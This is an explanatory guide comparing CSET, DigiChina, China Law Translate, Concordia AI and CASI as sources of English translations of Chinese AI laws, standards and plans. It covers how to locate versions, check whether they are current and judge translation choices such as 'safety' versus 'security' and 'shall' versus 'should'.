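# CSET Translations compared with DigiChina, China Law Translate, Concordia AI and the China Aerospace Studies Institute

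## The five sources and the documents they cover

Chinese government bodies publish many of their laws, rules, standards and plans on artificial intelligence, but they seldom issue official English versions. English-speaking readers know these documents largely through five sources: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the DigiChina project at Stanford University, the website China Law Translate, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) of the US Department of the Air Force.

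In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster, who edits DigiChina, recalls hearing people in Washington dismiss Chinese technology policy as secret, although anyone who reads Chinese can find a great deal of it in public. Other ways of learning about Chinese policy have become more limited. Tanner Greer, who directs another translation project, the Center for Strategic Translation, says in *Parsing China* that outsiders cannot enter most archives, officials no longer grant interviews and visas are hard to get. Researchers therefore rely more on published documents.

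Few organisations translate these documents, mainly because good translation is expensive. Jeremy Daum, the founder of China Law Translate, explained the economics in China Law & Policy's *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?* (2015). A law school or charity that pays a translator usually still needs an expert to review the result. Many people translate the same text for their own use and never share it, while the paid services concentrate on business law. Machine translation has since made a rough English version almost free, but readers who do not know Chinese still cannot tell where it is wrong.

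### Hosts, people and money

CSET is a policy research organisation within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It began in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker whose main causes include reducing risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy explains in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it made the grant because it expected governments to face more and more decisions about AI, and well-advised officials to make better ones. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the chief analyst of Chinese science and technology at the Open Source Enterprise, the part of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that works from public foreign material.

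Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million in August 2021, bringing its three grants to almost $102 million. LittleSis' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University* reproduces an early description of CSET that also names the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the Public Interest Technology University Network as funders. By August 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

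That money supports an in-house translation team, which is unusual for a think tank. The team publishes full English translations of foreign documents and "Translation Snapshots", short posts that summarise related translations and link to them. Ben Murphy manages the team. He spent 14 years at the CIA as a linguist, analyst, editor, instructor and translation manager, according to his CSET staff biography, *Ben Murphy*. He is fluent in Mandarin and studied in Taiwan and mainland China.

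The team chooses texts that reflect CSET's interest in technology and national power. CSET has translated a 2018 Ministry of Education plan for training AI specialists, a technology transfer plan and a local government's plan for "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Another translation lists the members of a ministry's AI expert group, and CSET added notes on each person from public information. Some of the work concerns other countries, including a December 2022 snapshot of Russian AI policy.

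DigiChina started on a far smaller scale. Analysts and academics from several institutions began informally, then took the idea to New America, a Washington think tank, where the project's first publications appeared in 2017. Rogier Creemers, a cofounder, teaches at Leiden University, whose Leiden Asia Centre became a partner. In 2018 the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint programme of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, gave DigiChina $250,000, less than half of one per cent of CSET's founding grant. Hwang justified the grant in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* by arguing that foreign debate about Chinese AI policy often took place without the primary sources. He described the project as a collaboration of volunteer translators and subject experts.

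DigiChina began publishing new work at Stanford in March 2021 and republished its older work there that October. New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021) says that only the Stanford versions will receive corrections, so readers who find an old New America copy should look for the Stanford version. DigiChina says the Ford Foundation now provides its major funding. The project mainly publishes translations with commentary, on subjects that include cybersecurity law, data governance, AI and China's push for technological independence.

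China Law Translate is the work of the legal scholar Jeremy Daum and volunteers. Daum is a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, which studies Chinese law and works with Chinese counterparts on legal reform. He lived in China for many years before returning to the United States, according to The Wire China. His research concerns criminal procedure, especially the treatment of juveniles and people with mental illness, according to ChinaFile. He started the site in 2013 for reasons unrelated to AI. China had just revised its Criminal Procedure Law, and the law and three sets of official rules on applying it ran to more than 1,900 articles. Daum wanted a shared place where people could translate such texts once and argue about the wording.

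The site emphasises public law, which governs the state's dealings with citizens and companies. Two of its busiest early translations were of draft laws on domestic violence and counter-terrorism, which Daum thought others were unlikely to translate. Public law also includes rules on AI services.

Concordia AI calls itself a Beijing-based social enterprise, an organisation that uses business methods for a public purpose, and it focuses on AI safety and governance. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025). An older profile, GovAI's *Brian Tse*, lists the organisation as Concordia Consulting.

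Concordia AI mainly publishes analysis in English, which quotes and summarises Chinese documents, but readers who need the full text of a regulation must usually look elsewhere. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, had reached its thirty-first brief by 29 October 2026, and in July 2026 the organisation released a new edition of its report on the state of AI safety in China. It also tests models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks severe risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. Concordia takes part in some of the work it describes. Its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* discloses that in 2026 the organisation joined the AI safety working group of TC260, the Chinese committee that writes national cybersecurity standards.

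CASI is part of the US Air Force's Air University at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama, and the Air Force has supported it since 2017 through the university's LeMay Center. Its fact sheet, *China Aerospace Studies Institute*, lists eight staff: a director, three uniformed members of the Air Force and four other civilians, all of whom read and speak Chinese. CASI ranks primary source research and translation as its first task, ahead of helping with wargames and teaching officers. It studies Chinese aerospace, which it defines broadly to include cyber and missile work and the civilian industry behind them.

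CASI publishes its translations in a series called "In Their Own Words". The texts are mostly about how to fight. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, for example, was written by faculty at China's Academy of Military Sciences as an overall statement of Chinese strategy and reviewed at a very high level. CASI's *PLA's Science of Military Strategy (2013)* credits several partners for the series, including the contractor BluePath Labs and the China Maritime Studies Institute, a US Navy counterpart to CASI. The series is useful for learning what Chinese officers write about war, including the place of new technology in it, but it contains little on China's rules for chatbots.

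### Kinds of Chinese document

The legal force of a Chinese document depends first on who issued it. English labels can hide this, because writers use "regulation" for texts of different rank.

The National People's Congress (China's legislature) or its Standing Committee passes laws, which rank below only the constitution. China had no single national law on AI as of 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), although the government says it will speed up work on one. The legislature has instead added some AI provisions to older laws. In October 2025 it revised the Cybersecurity Law and added Article 20, which commits the state to support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. The article is in a chapter on what the state will promote, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that it gives AI developers no new duties.

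The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank next. One article of its Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025, requires providers of generative AI services to manage the security of their training data.

Most of China's binding AI rules come from the next level down, the ministries and agencies, and above all from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Their Chinese titles usually contain the word 办法 ("measures") or 规定 ("provisions"). The three rules that the Carnegie Endowment (2023) singled out as most concrete and influential all come from this level: the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the 2022 rules on synthetic media and the rules on generative AI, then still in draft. On 10 April 2026, the regulator and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions. These cover services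 that offer continuous emotional interaction and forbid providers from offering minors a virtual partner.

Chinese authorities usually publish a draft of such a text for comment before they finalize it. Drafts are not binding, and the duties in them can become stricter or looser. CSET translated the draft measures on ethics reviews of AI research, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*. That draft required institutions to set up ethics committees only where conditions permitted, but the final version of April 2026 dropped this qualification. The measures on AI companions became looser in one respect. The draft required a human to take over a conversation in high-risk situations such as suicidal thoughts, whereas the final text calls for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. The National Data Administration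 published a more recent draft, on data rules for AI, on 26 November 2026. It contains twelve measures, according to 高 (2026), in *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The draft is titled "opinions", a form that Chinese agencies use for policy guidance, so even the final version will probably work more through later rules than through direct duties.

National standards set out technical requirements. Mandatory standards have the prefix GB, and recommended ones have GB/T. TC260 also issues technical documents, which have less authority than national standards and take less time to produce. The committee's requirements for generative AI services first appeared in February 2024 as a technical document that sorted risks into five categories. It also advised providers to watch for longer-term dangers, including deception, self-replication and help with biological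 or chemical weapons. Ng, a member of Concordia's staff, pointed out in the talk *AI Policy in China* that the first draft of a national standard based on the document, in May 2024, did not specify those longer-term dangers. The finished standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

Such texts have more practical force than the word "recommended" suggests. The binding rules require developers to assess the safety of their generative AI services and then register them with the authorities. In 2024, Ng explained, those assessments largely followed the TC260 technical document. A company that ignored it would have struggled to show that it had met the binding requirement.

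Plans state goals and assign work to officials. The best-known AI plan is the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017, which DigiChina translated. Regulators cannot enforce a plan against a company, but it shows where money and official attention are likely to go. Resolutions of the Communist Party's leadership work in a similar way and carry great political weight. A July 2024 resolution called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, and Ng considers it one of the strongest public signals of concern among top leaders.

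Scholars' drafts rank lowest and have no legal force. They are easy to misread because academics write them in the form of a statute, with numbered articles and prohibitions. The government's announcement in 2023 that it planned an AI law prompted several of these drafts. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law each wrote one of about 30 pages, and in April 2026 scholars at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law". Some of the drafters have influence. Zhang Linghan led the draft from the University of Political Science and Law, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that she has also argued in party and legal newspapers that AI calls for changes across many existing laws, not just one new statute. An English translation of her group's draft is good evidence of what a well-placed scholar wants, but it doesn't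 reliably indicate what the legislature will pass.

The five sources cover different parts of this range. China Law Translate is strongest on laws and binding rules, while CSET and DigiChina also translate plans and other policy papers. Concordia AI comments on documents ranging from statutes to scholars' drafts. CASI's military texts mostly fall outside the range, because a strategy textbook has authority within the armed forces but is not a source of law.

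| Source | Host | Country | Main product | Core subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Georgetown University | United States | Translations and research reports | Emerging technology and security |
| DigiChina | Stanford University | United States | Translations with commentary | Chinese technology policy |
| China Law Translate | Independent site; its founder works at Yale | United States | Translations of laws and rules | Chinese public law |
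| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | China | Analysis in English | AI safety and governance |
| CASI | Air University, US Air Force | United States | Military translations and research | Chinese aerospace and strategy |

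## Finding an English version and checking that it is current

The best starting point for a search is the document's Chinese title, because English titles vary. For example, Mok (2026), writing for a subscription law service, lists the draft rules on AI companions as *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic Interaction Services Using Artificial Intelligence*. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the same rules as *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic Interactive Artificial Intelligence Services*, and Roeingh (2026) calls them "Provisional Measures" in *Love, Simulated*. "Tentative", "interim" and "provisional" all translate one Chinese word, 暂行, so a search for one can miss versions that use the others. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy Research*, a community list with entries up to October 2026, gives Chinese titles, English titles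 and dates. The title and issuer usually show what kind of document it is, which determines the source to try first.

### Where to look first

China Law Translate is the first place to look for binding rules. For example, it has an English text of the 2023 measures on generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August that year. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, has a copy titled *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). AGORA warns that its copies may omit footnotes, tables and translators' notes, so they are useful for searching, but anyone quoting a passage should use the linked original translation. CSET is the second place to look. In spring 2026 it published English versions of the amended Cybersecurity Law and of China's export control regulation for dual-use goods and technologies.

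CSET is the first place to look for standards. Its snapshot of 19 December 2025 links to five translations on generative AI: the TC260 technical document of February 2024, three draft national standards and the government's guidelines for writing AI standards. CSET's translation of the finished standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in May 2026 as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). It is more than 40 pages long and includes an appendix on how to test a service.

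CSET is also the best first choice for recent industrial plans. In July 2026 it published translations of the "AI + Education" Action Plan and, at about the same time, a plan for the electronics industry. DigiChina is the source to use for the 2017 AI development plan. CASI's *In Their Own Words* page also has that translation, reposted with DigiChina's permission because the plan is "of particular interest to the CASI community".

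CSET is also strong on white papers from Chinese think tanks. A CSET snapshot from November 2023 lists seven complete translations, including a 2022 overview of AI from the industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CASI is the first choice for military texts, and its holdings include *The Science of Military Strategy*.

Concordia AI's newsletter is a good way to learn that a document exists. One issue in spring 2026 covered the final rules on companions, the final measures on AI ethics reviews, a scholars' draft from Nanjing and a 90-page TC260 report on AI agents. Concordia AI summarised the TC260 report in some detail, including its 11 security threats and eight proposed new standards.

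Some of these sources are more active than others. CSET has translated steadily through 2025 and 2026. Its newest translations in early October 2026 were a guide urging Chinese governments to use AI models for paperwork, surveillance and disaster prediction, a notice on AI teaching in schools, and a press release rejecting American accusations that Chinese companies had distilled US models (trained their own models on the outputs of US ones). CSET listed them alongside its reports on chips and military AI.

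DigiChina's recent work is mostly analysis. In June 2026 its home page still led with an item from 16 December 2025 about *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief on China's openly downloadable models written with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Below it were an explainer on how Chinese writers discuss "agentic AI" and a forum on Xi Jinping's remarks to a Politburo study session on AI. The DigiChina newsletter archive runs to May 2025, and the last issue to announce a translated AI rule is from April 2023. DigiChina is therefore unlikely to be much help with documents from 2026, although its older translations remain useful.

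### Draft or final

After finding an English text, the next step is to check whether it translates a draft or a finished rule. The Chinese phrase 征求意见稿 marks a draft, and translators render it as "draft for comment", "draft for feedback" or something similar. "Interim" and "trial" describe finished rules that the authorities expect to revise later, and such rules bind companies from the day they take effect. A title can combine "trial" with a draft label, as in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), whose Chinese title adds "draft for public feedback" after "trial".

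That document also shows how a new translation can be out of date on the day it appears. China's industry ministry posted the draft on 7 August 2025, and the final version came out in April 2026. CSET published its English version of the draft on 12 May, with a note at the top saying that a final version exists and that CSET is translating it. In early October, the final text had still not appeared among CSET's new translations. Someone who skipped the note would have missed the final version's stricter duty to set up ethics committees and its new conflict-of-interest rule, which bars an outside service centre from carrying out both the initial review and the later expert review of the same project.

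The title changed from "management services" in the draft to "review and services" in the final version, so a search for the old title may not find the new text. Concordia places the change to the committee requirement in Article 9. In CSET's English draft, that article is labeled as a second "Article 4" and appears between Articles 8 and 10.

Sources differ even on the date of the final measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026) gives 20 March as the date of adoption, Concordia gives 2 April as the date of issue, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) gives 3 April. Officials probably signed the measures in March and released them some days later. The Geopolitechs newsletter included a full unofficial English translation, so readers did not have to wait for one from CSET.

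Databases can also be out of date. An earlier and more general set of ethics rules went through the same two stages. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* has a note that ten ministries issued the final version in September 2023, and links to its translation. AGORA's entry for the same draft, with text collected in March 2025, still lists it as not finalized, with a warning that it may be out of date. AGORA's entry for the generative AI measures wrongly dates their proposal to July 2024, a year after they were enacted.

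Old lists of links can also lead readers to outdated versions. CASI's page on DigiChina links to a translation of the Cybersecurity Law as it took effect in June 2017. Readers who need the current text should use CSET's translation of the law as amended in October 2025. An old translation is still useful, for instance, for showing what a law required at the time of a past event, but anyone citing it should name the version.

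Sometimes there is no public final text to translate. China issued GB/T 45654-2025 on 25 April 2025, but TC260 did not put it online until 30 June. Two companion standards, on data annotation and training data, were also final in April, but CSET had seen no public full text of either by 19 December. By then the annotation standard had been in force since 1 November, according to *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a vendor's page that offers an English version to order. Copies therefore seem to have circulated commercially, but readers who relied on free sources had only the 2024 drafts.

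### How long translations take

CSET prints the Chinese and English dates of its translations, so its translation lag is easy to calculate. The table gives the lag for the five documents in the December 2025 snapshot, for two that CSET published in May 2026, and for one DigiChina translation.

| Document | Chinese text | English text | Source | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 technical document on generative AI | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | CSET | 35 |
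| Draft generative AI standard | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | CSET | 202 |
| Guidelines for writing AI standards | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | CSET | 456 |
| Draft data annotation standard | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | CSET | 573 |
| Draft training data standard | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | CSET | 583 |
| Draft AI ethics measures | 7 August 2025 | 12 May 2026 | CSET | 278 |
| Final generative AI standard | 30 June 2025 (online) | 28 May 2026 | CSET | 332 |
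| Draft generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 12 April 2023 | DigiChina | 1 |

The median delay for the five snapshot documents is 456 days, or about 15 months. This is not an estimate of CSET's usual speed, because CSET chose the five as its "most noteworthy" translations on one subject, not at random. Its translations of white papers generally came out faster. Four of the seven in the 2023 snapshot appeared in English within 71 days, while the others took 195, 465 and 839 days. The slowest was of a paper from January 2018, a year before CSET existed.

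A long lag also doesn't necessarily mean that CSET translates slowly, because the lag includes the time before anyone decided to translate the document. CSET published the annotation and training data drafts in autumn 2025, when they were already 18 months old and China had replaced both. The most likely reason is that the final versions were not public, so the drafts were the best evidence of what the standards required. The 35-day lag for the TC260 technical document is a better guide to how quickly CSET can publish a translation when a text seems urgent. CSET credits an outside firm, Etcetera Language Group, as translator of both May 2026 documents and Ben Murphy as editor, so its speed also depends on contractors.

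The regulator released its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, according to TAGAlliances' *China's New Measures on Generative AI Services* (2023), and DigiChina was impressively fast, announcing its English version the next day. The final measures replaced the draft 90 days later, on 10 July, and were softer and friendlier to business in the view of TAGAlliances, a network of professional firms. DigiChina's text was therefore useful in April 2023, but a reader today needs China Law Translate's version of the final rules. How quickly China Law Translate produced that version is unclear from AGORA's copy, which dates the measures but not the translation.

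These dates matter most to people who must act on a rule. CSET's English version of the final generative AI standard came out almost seven months after the standard took effect. Researchers studying Chinese policy can work with that delay, but a company that had to comply from the first day needed a translation sooner.

### When there is no translation

CSET has a translation request form on its website and invites readers to write to Murphy with feedback on translations. A useful request would include the Chinese title, a link to the source and the version needed. CSET does not promise to translate what readers ask for, and given the lags described above, a request is probably too slow for urgent needs.

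Two other free sources are worth checking first. Interpret: China is a translation project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. It covers speeches and articles as well as policy documents. CSIS selects texts with the help of subject experts, who consider the author's standing, how widely the text is cited, and whether it gives the official line or a new argument that might influence policy. It is therefore a better source for debates among Chinese scholars than for technical standards.

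ChinAI is a newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, who translates Chinese writing on AI roughly every week. Free and paying subscribers get the same content. It is especially useful for think-tank reports too recent for CSET's 2023 list. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* translates the first half of one CAICT report. In 2026 ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* featured a November 2025 report that recaps the think tank's safety tests. In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two of them high risk and nine medium risk. Ding says he got through only half of the 40-page report, so readers should check how much of it a translation covers before concluding anything from what is missing.

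Machine translation can serve as a stopgap for a few days. The blog post *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) reproduced a Google translation of the final ethics measures on 8 April 2026, within a week of their release. The blogger found it "very clumsy and difficult to follow in places" and asked readers for a more accurate one. A rough translation like this is enough to show whether a document is relevant, but not to establish what a particular article requires.

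### A search for the rules on AI companions

The 2026 measures on AI companions are a good test because they are binding, recent and widely discussed. The regulator published the draft on 27 December 2025 and the final version on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July.

China Law Translate is the first place to look because these are binding rules. Tech Jack Solutions' *China Drafts Rules for Emotionally Interactive AI* (2026), a vendor's brief, credits the site as its source, which is indirect evidence that the site covered the draft. The brief is unreliable in other ways, since it dates the draft to early April 2026 and describes the consultation as still open, although Digital Policy Alert records that it closed on 25 January. Readers who go to China Law Translate should therefore check which of the two versions they have found.

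CSET's lists of new publications from spring to early October 2026 include neither version. DigiChina's home page had nothing on the subject in June, two months after the final rules came out. CASI's series covers military subjects, so it is unlikely to include either version.

Concordia AI has no full translation, but it compares the final text with the draft article by article. The final rules are narrower than the draft and exempt tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants. They replace the draft's single mode for minors with several modes for different ages, and providers need a parent's consent to serve children under 14.

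Outside the five sources, Mok's entry appeared on 16 January 2026, 20 days after the draft, but only subscribers can read the document. Roeingh's article of October 2026 is free and covers the final measures in more detail than Concordia does, with many short quotations in English. It includes figures a company would need. Providers must remind users after two hours of continuous use. They must carry out a security assessment when a service launches, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Fines go up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm.

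The Carnegie Endowment published an analysis of the measures in February 2026, when only the draft existed. The analysis describes rules for AI products that communicate and think in human-like ways and engage in emotional interaction. It is still useful for understanding why the regulator acted, but anyone deciding whether a particular chatbot is covered needs the narrower definition in Article 2 of the final text.

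## Judging the wording of a translation

A complete, up-to-date translation can still mislead, because one Chinese word may have several English equivalents that imply different duties. How far to trust the wording depends partly on how the publisher produced the translation.

### How each source produces its English text

CSET gives the fullest record of its process. For example, it translated *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the scholars' draft by Zhang Linghan's group. The first page of the translation names the seven drafters and their institutions in English and Chinese. It also gives the WeChat account that posted the Chinese text on 16 March 2024, a link to an archived copy and the translation date, 2 May 2024. The translation credits Etcetera Language Group as translator and Ben Murphy as editor, as do CSET's May 2026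 translations. An outside agency therefore seems to write many of the first drafts, which Murphy then edits.

China Law Translate began with volunteers. In 2015 its software split each law into single sentences, and any visitor could open a panel, compare the English with the Chinese and change the English for everyone. Untranslated sentences stayed in Chinese. Contributors could work anonymously, but the site recorded every change, so Daum could undo vandalism. When China Law & Policy asked how he guaranteed accuracy, he replied that he didn't, although any reader could correct a mistake. Few did, since only about 1% of visitors had ever opened the panel.

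How the site works now is less clear. The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing Is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025) calls the translations open-source and Daum a contributing editor. That fits the original model but doesn't show who writes the first drafts today or whether anyone reviews them before publication. The site's good reputation is a reason to start there, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence is translated accurately.

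CASI translated at least one major text, the *2020 Science of Military Strategy*, with an "automated CASI translation engine", and it warns readers to expect "inconsistencies and errors". The Chinese book is by the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), not the Academy of Military Sciences, which produced the 2013 book of the same title. Anyone who quotes the translation as evidence of Chinese doctrine should first check the sentence against the Chinese.

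DigiChina has a house style for its translations, but it also publishes guest translations that its editors have not checked. One is *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which has a notice at the top that DigiChina did not edit it for accuracy or house style. Concordia AI, which rarely produces full translations, organised this one, and Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou edited it. The contributors included two experienced people, Murphy of CSET and Rogier Creemers, DigiChina's cofounder.

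### Four checks

A reader can check a translation in four steps:

1. Find out who translated and edited it.
2. See whether the Chinese text is at hand.
3. Look at how the translator handled the key terms.
4. Read the notes.

The Model Law and the scholars' draft make good test cases because they cover similar subjects in different English. The Model Law, written by a group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has 73 articles. It would require a government permit for AI products on a "Negative List" and a simpler filing for everything else. According to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, the drafters meant it as a reference for legislators and expected to revise it. Version 2.0 followed in 2024, so the English text is out of date. The scholars' draft has 96 articles and places extra duties on "critical AI", a category that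 includes some large general-purpose models.

Both translations name their editors and so pass the first check. Neither is official, but an official translation would need checking too. China Focus' *What's Lost in Translation?* compares passages from 91 Chinese foreign policy speeches and documents with the government's own English versions and finds critical differences.

On the second check, DigiChina does slightly better. It prints the whole Chinese text below the English, while CSET links to the original and an archived copy. Having the Chinese on the same page makes errors in the Model Law translation easy to find:

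- **Article 6.** The Chinese requires developers, providers and users to take measures to explain the purpose, principles and effects of their AI. In the English they must ensure that these "adhere to" principles of openness and transparency, and the duty to explain has disappeared.
- **Article 26.** Applicants for a permit must submit summaries of system logs. The English has "daily summary records", probably because the Chinese word for "log" contains the character for "day".
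- **Article 64.** The English omits the second paragraph, which tells regulators to cancel a provider's filing in certain cases, such as when they have revoked its business licence.

Checking the Chinese text can also show that an apparent translation error was in the original. In the English, Article 63 sets a fine for working without a permit in violation of Article 32, but Article 32 is about answering questions from the public, and the permit requirement is in Article 24. The Chinese has the same wrong number, so the drafters made the mistake.

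### 安全: safety or security

The word 安全 (anquan) can mean "safety" or "security". In English writing on AI, "safety" usually suggests preventing a system from causing harm, while "security" suggests protecting it from attackers.

The first sentence of Article 33 of the Model Law uses 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", three times. Developers and providers must carry out 安全 testing before release, prevent 安全 risks associated with network data, and guarantee 安全 and stable operation throughout the system's life. The English translation has "security" for the first two and "safety/security" for the third. The mention of network data supports "security" for the second use, but the first could have either meaning. An English reader will probably take "security testing" to mean a search for weaknesses that hackers could exploit, while "safety testing" might suggest tests for dangerous advice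 or loss of human control. A reader therefore can't tell from the English alone whether the drafters wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

Concordia's translators explain in a note that they used "security" for cybersecurity, data security and social stability, and "safety" for subjects closer to AI safety as the international scientific community understands it. Where they thought the drafters meant both, they wrote "safety/security". In Article 33 they chose "security" twice, although Concordia works on AI safety and might be suspected of overusing "safety".

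CSET's note on the scholars' draft explains only that the translator chose between "safety" and "security" case by case, which can make one idea look like two. Under Article 9 of the translation, developers and providers must assess "safety risks", while Article 42 requires a "security risk assessment". A reader could take these for separate exercises, one about accidents and one about hackers. But the Article 42 assessment must cover bias, discrimination and ethics review, which few English speakers would call security.

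CSET's later notes are more precise. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* is CSET's translation of a Chinese draft standard that came with its own English title, which used the word "security". The translator chose "safety" in most places because the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. By November 2025, CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* used four renderings: "safety", "security", "safety and security" and "safety or security".

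CSET and Concordia thus draw the line in different places, which matters most for political censorship. According to CSET's introduction to the generative AI standard, the standard mainly aims to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. CSET generally calls this "safety". Under Concordia's rule it would probably be "security", because it concerns social stability. However, CSET used "Content Security" as the heading of Article 47 of the scholars' draft, which deals with prohibited content. If someone measures China's interest in AI safety by counting the word "safety" in English translations, the result will partly reflect the translators' word choices.

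### 应当: shall, should or must

Chinese legal texts usually express a duty with 应当 (yingdang). Translating it as "shall" or "must" makes the duty sound binding, whereas "should" can sound like advice.

The Model Law translation renders 应当 as "should" in some places and "must" in others. Under Article 33 developers "should" test their systems before release, while under Article 30 they "must" display their permit number. An English reader would conclude that the drafters cared more about displaying the number than about testing, but the Chinese uses 应当 for both. The translation also uses "must" in the third paragraph of Article 33, where developers "must ensure traceability", although the Chinese has no 应当 there.

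Readers who don't know Chinese can sometimes detect this problem from the surrounding text. Article 24 of the English translation says that a company "should" obtain a permit before it works on a product on the Negative List. Alone, that sentence could be read as advice, but the next one prohibits such work without a permit, and Article 63 sets a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. Some duties have no such clues. The general fines in Article 61 apply to breaches of Articles 34 to 51, so they don't cover the test or the permit number. A developer that skipped the test could still face a claim for damages under Article 66 if its AI harmed someone.

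CSET's approach is clearer. In Article 3 of the scholars' draft, it translates 应当 as "shall", with the Chinese in brackets, and it uses "shall" for duties from then on. Both proposals set a fine of up to one million yuan for a company that refuses to correct a violation. In CSET's English the company "shall be fined", while in the Model Law it "should be fined", which makes the fine sound optional for the regulator.

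"Shall" can also make a provision look stronger than it is. Article 3 uses it to require that AI development be "people-centered", a principle so broad that a court would struggle to enforce it. Both texts are also only proposals, so even the provisions that use "shall" are not binding.

The choice of word matters more when the text being translated has legal force, as with the 2023 measures on generative AI, which China Law Translate has translated. The copy on AGORA passes only part of the first check, because it names the website as translator but no individual translator or editor. Readers should go to the original page on China Law Translate and compare the article with the Chinese before treating a "shall" or "should" in that copy as a company's legal duty.

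### 通用人工智能: general AI or AGI

The term 通用人工智能 can mean "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually implies human-like abilities in all areas, or "general purpose AI", which is much broader. In a note to Article 17, CSET explains that it prefers "general AI". Zhang and colleagues define the term in Article 94 as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that can be applied in multiple fields, and the definition does not require human-like cognition.

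But the sentence to which CSET attached this note uses "AGI". Article 77 also uses "AGI" where it requires developers to make it safe through value alignment and other technical means, assess it regularly and report the results to the authorities. Article 94 defines "general AI", so a reader who looks there for "AGI" won't find it.

This is the most serious mistake in CSET's translation, because it changes who seems to be covered. The term "AGI" makes Article 77 look like a rule for machines that may not exist yet, but under the definition in Article 94 it could plausibly apply to the general-purpose models that companies already sell. A reader who skipped the note could badly misjudge how ambitious the proposal was.

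### Notes, copies and the glossary

CSET's web page for the scholars' draft shows only the first three articles and two notes, both on how to translate "inside" and "outside" China's borders. The notes on 安全 and 通用人工智能 are only in the PDF, so they are easy to miss.

They are also missing from AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), a copy of CSET's translation. AGORA prints "AGI" in Article 17 with no explanation. Its wording also differs from the PDF in several places:

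| Article | CSET's PDF | AGORA's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "safety" | "safety and security" |
| 8 | "AI security" | "AI safety and security" |
| 42 | "security risk assessment" | "safety risk assessment" |
| 50 | "compute, parameters, and scale of use" | "compute, parameters, or scale of use" |
| 70 | "safety and legality" | "security and legality" |

AGORA collected its text in October 2024, more than five months after the date on the PDF. CSET may have issued more than one version, but the difference is not explained on either page.

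The most important change is in Article 50, which sets out when a large model counts as critical AI. If "and" joins the criteria, a model seems to need high computing power, many parameters and heavy use, whereas with "or" any one of these is enough, so a huge model with few users could qualify. Its developer would then need a yearly security assessment, a dedicated security office and an emergency plan. If the model caused harm, the provider would have to prove that it was not at fault. Chinese lists often contain no word for "and" or "or", so the original may be ambiguous too. Anyone relying on this article would need to check the Chinese text or ask someone who can read it.

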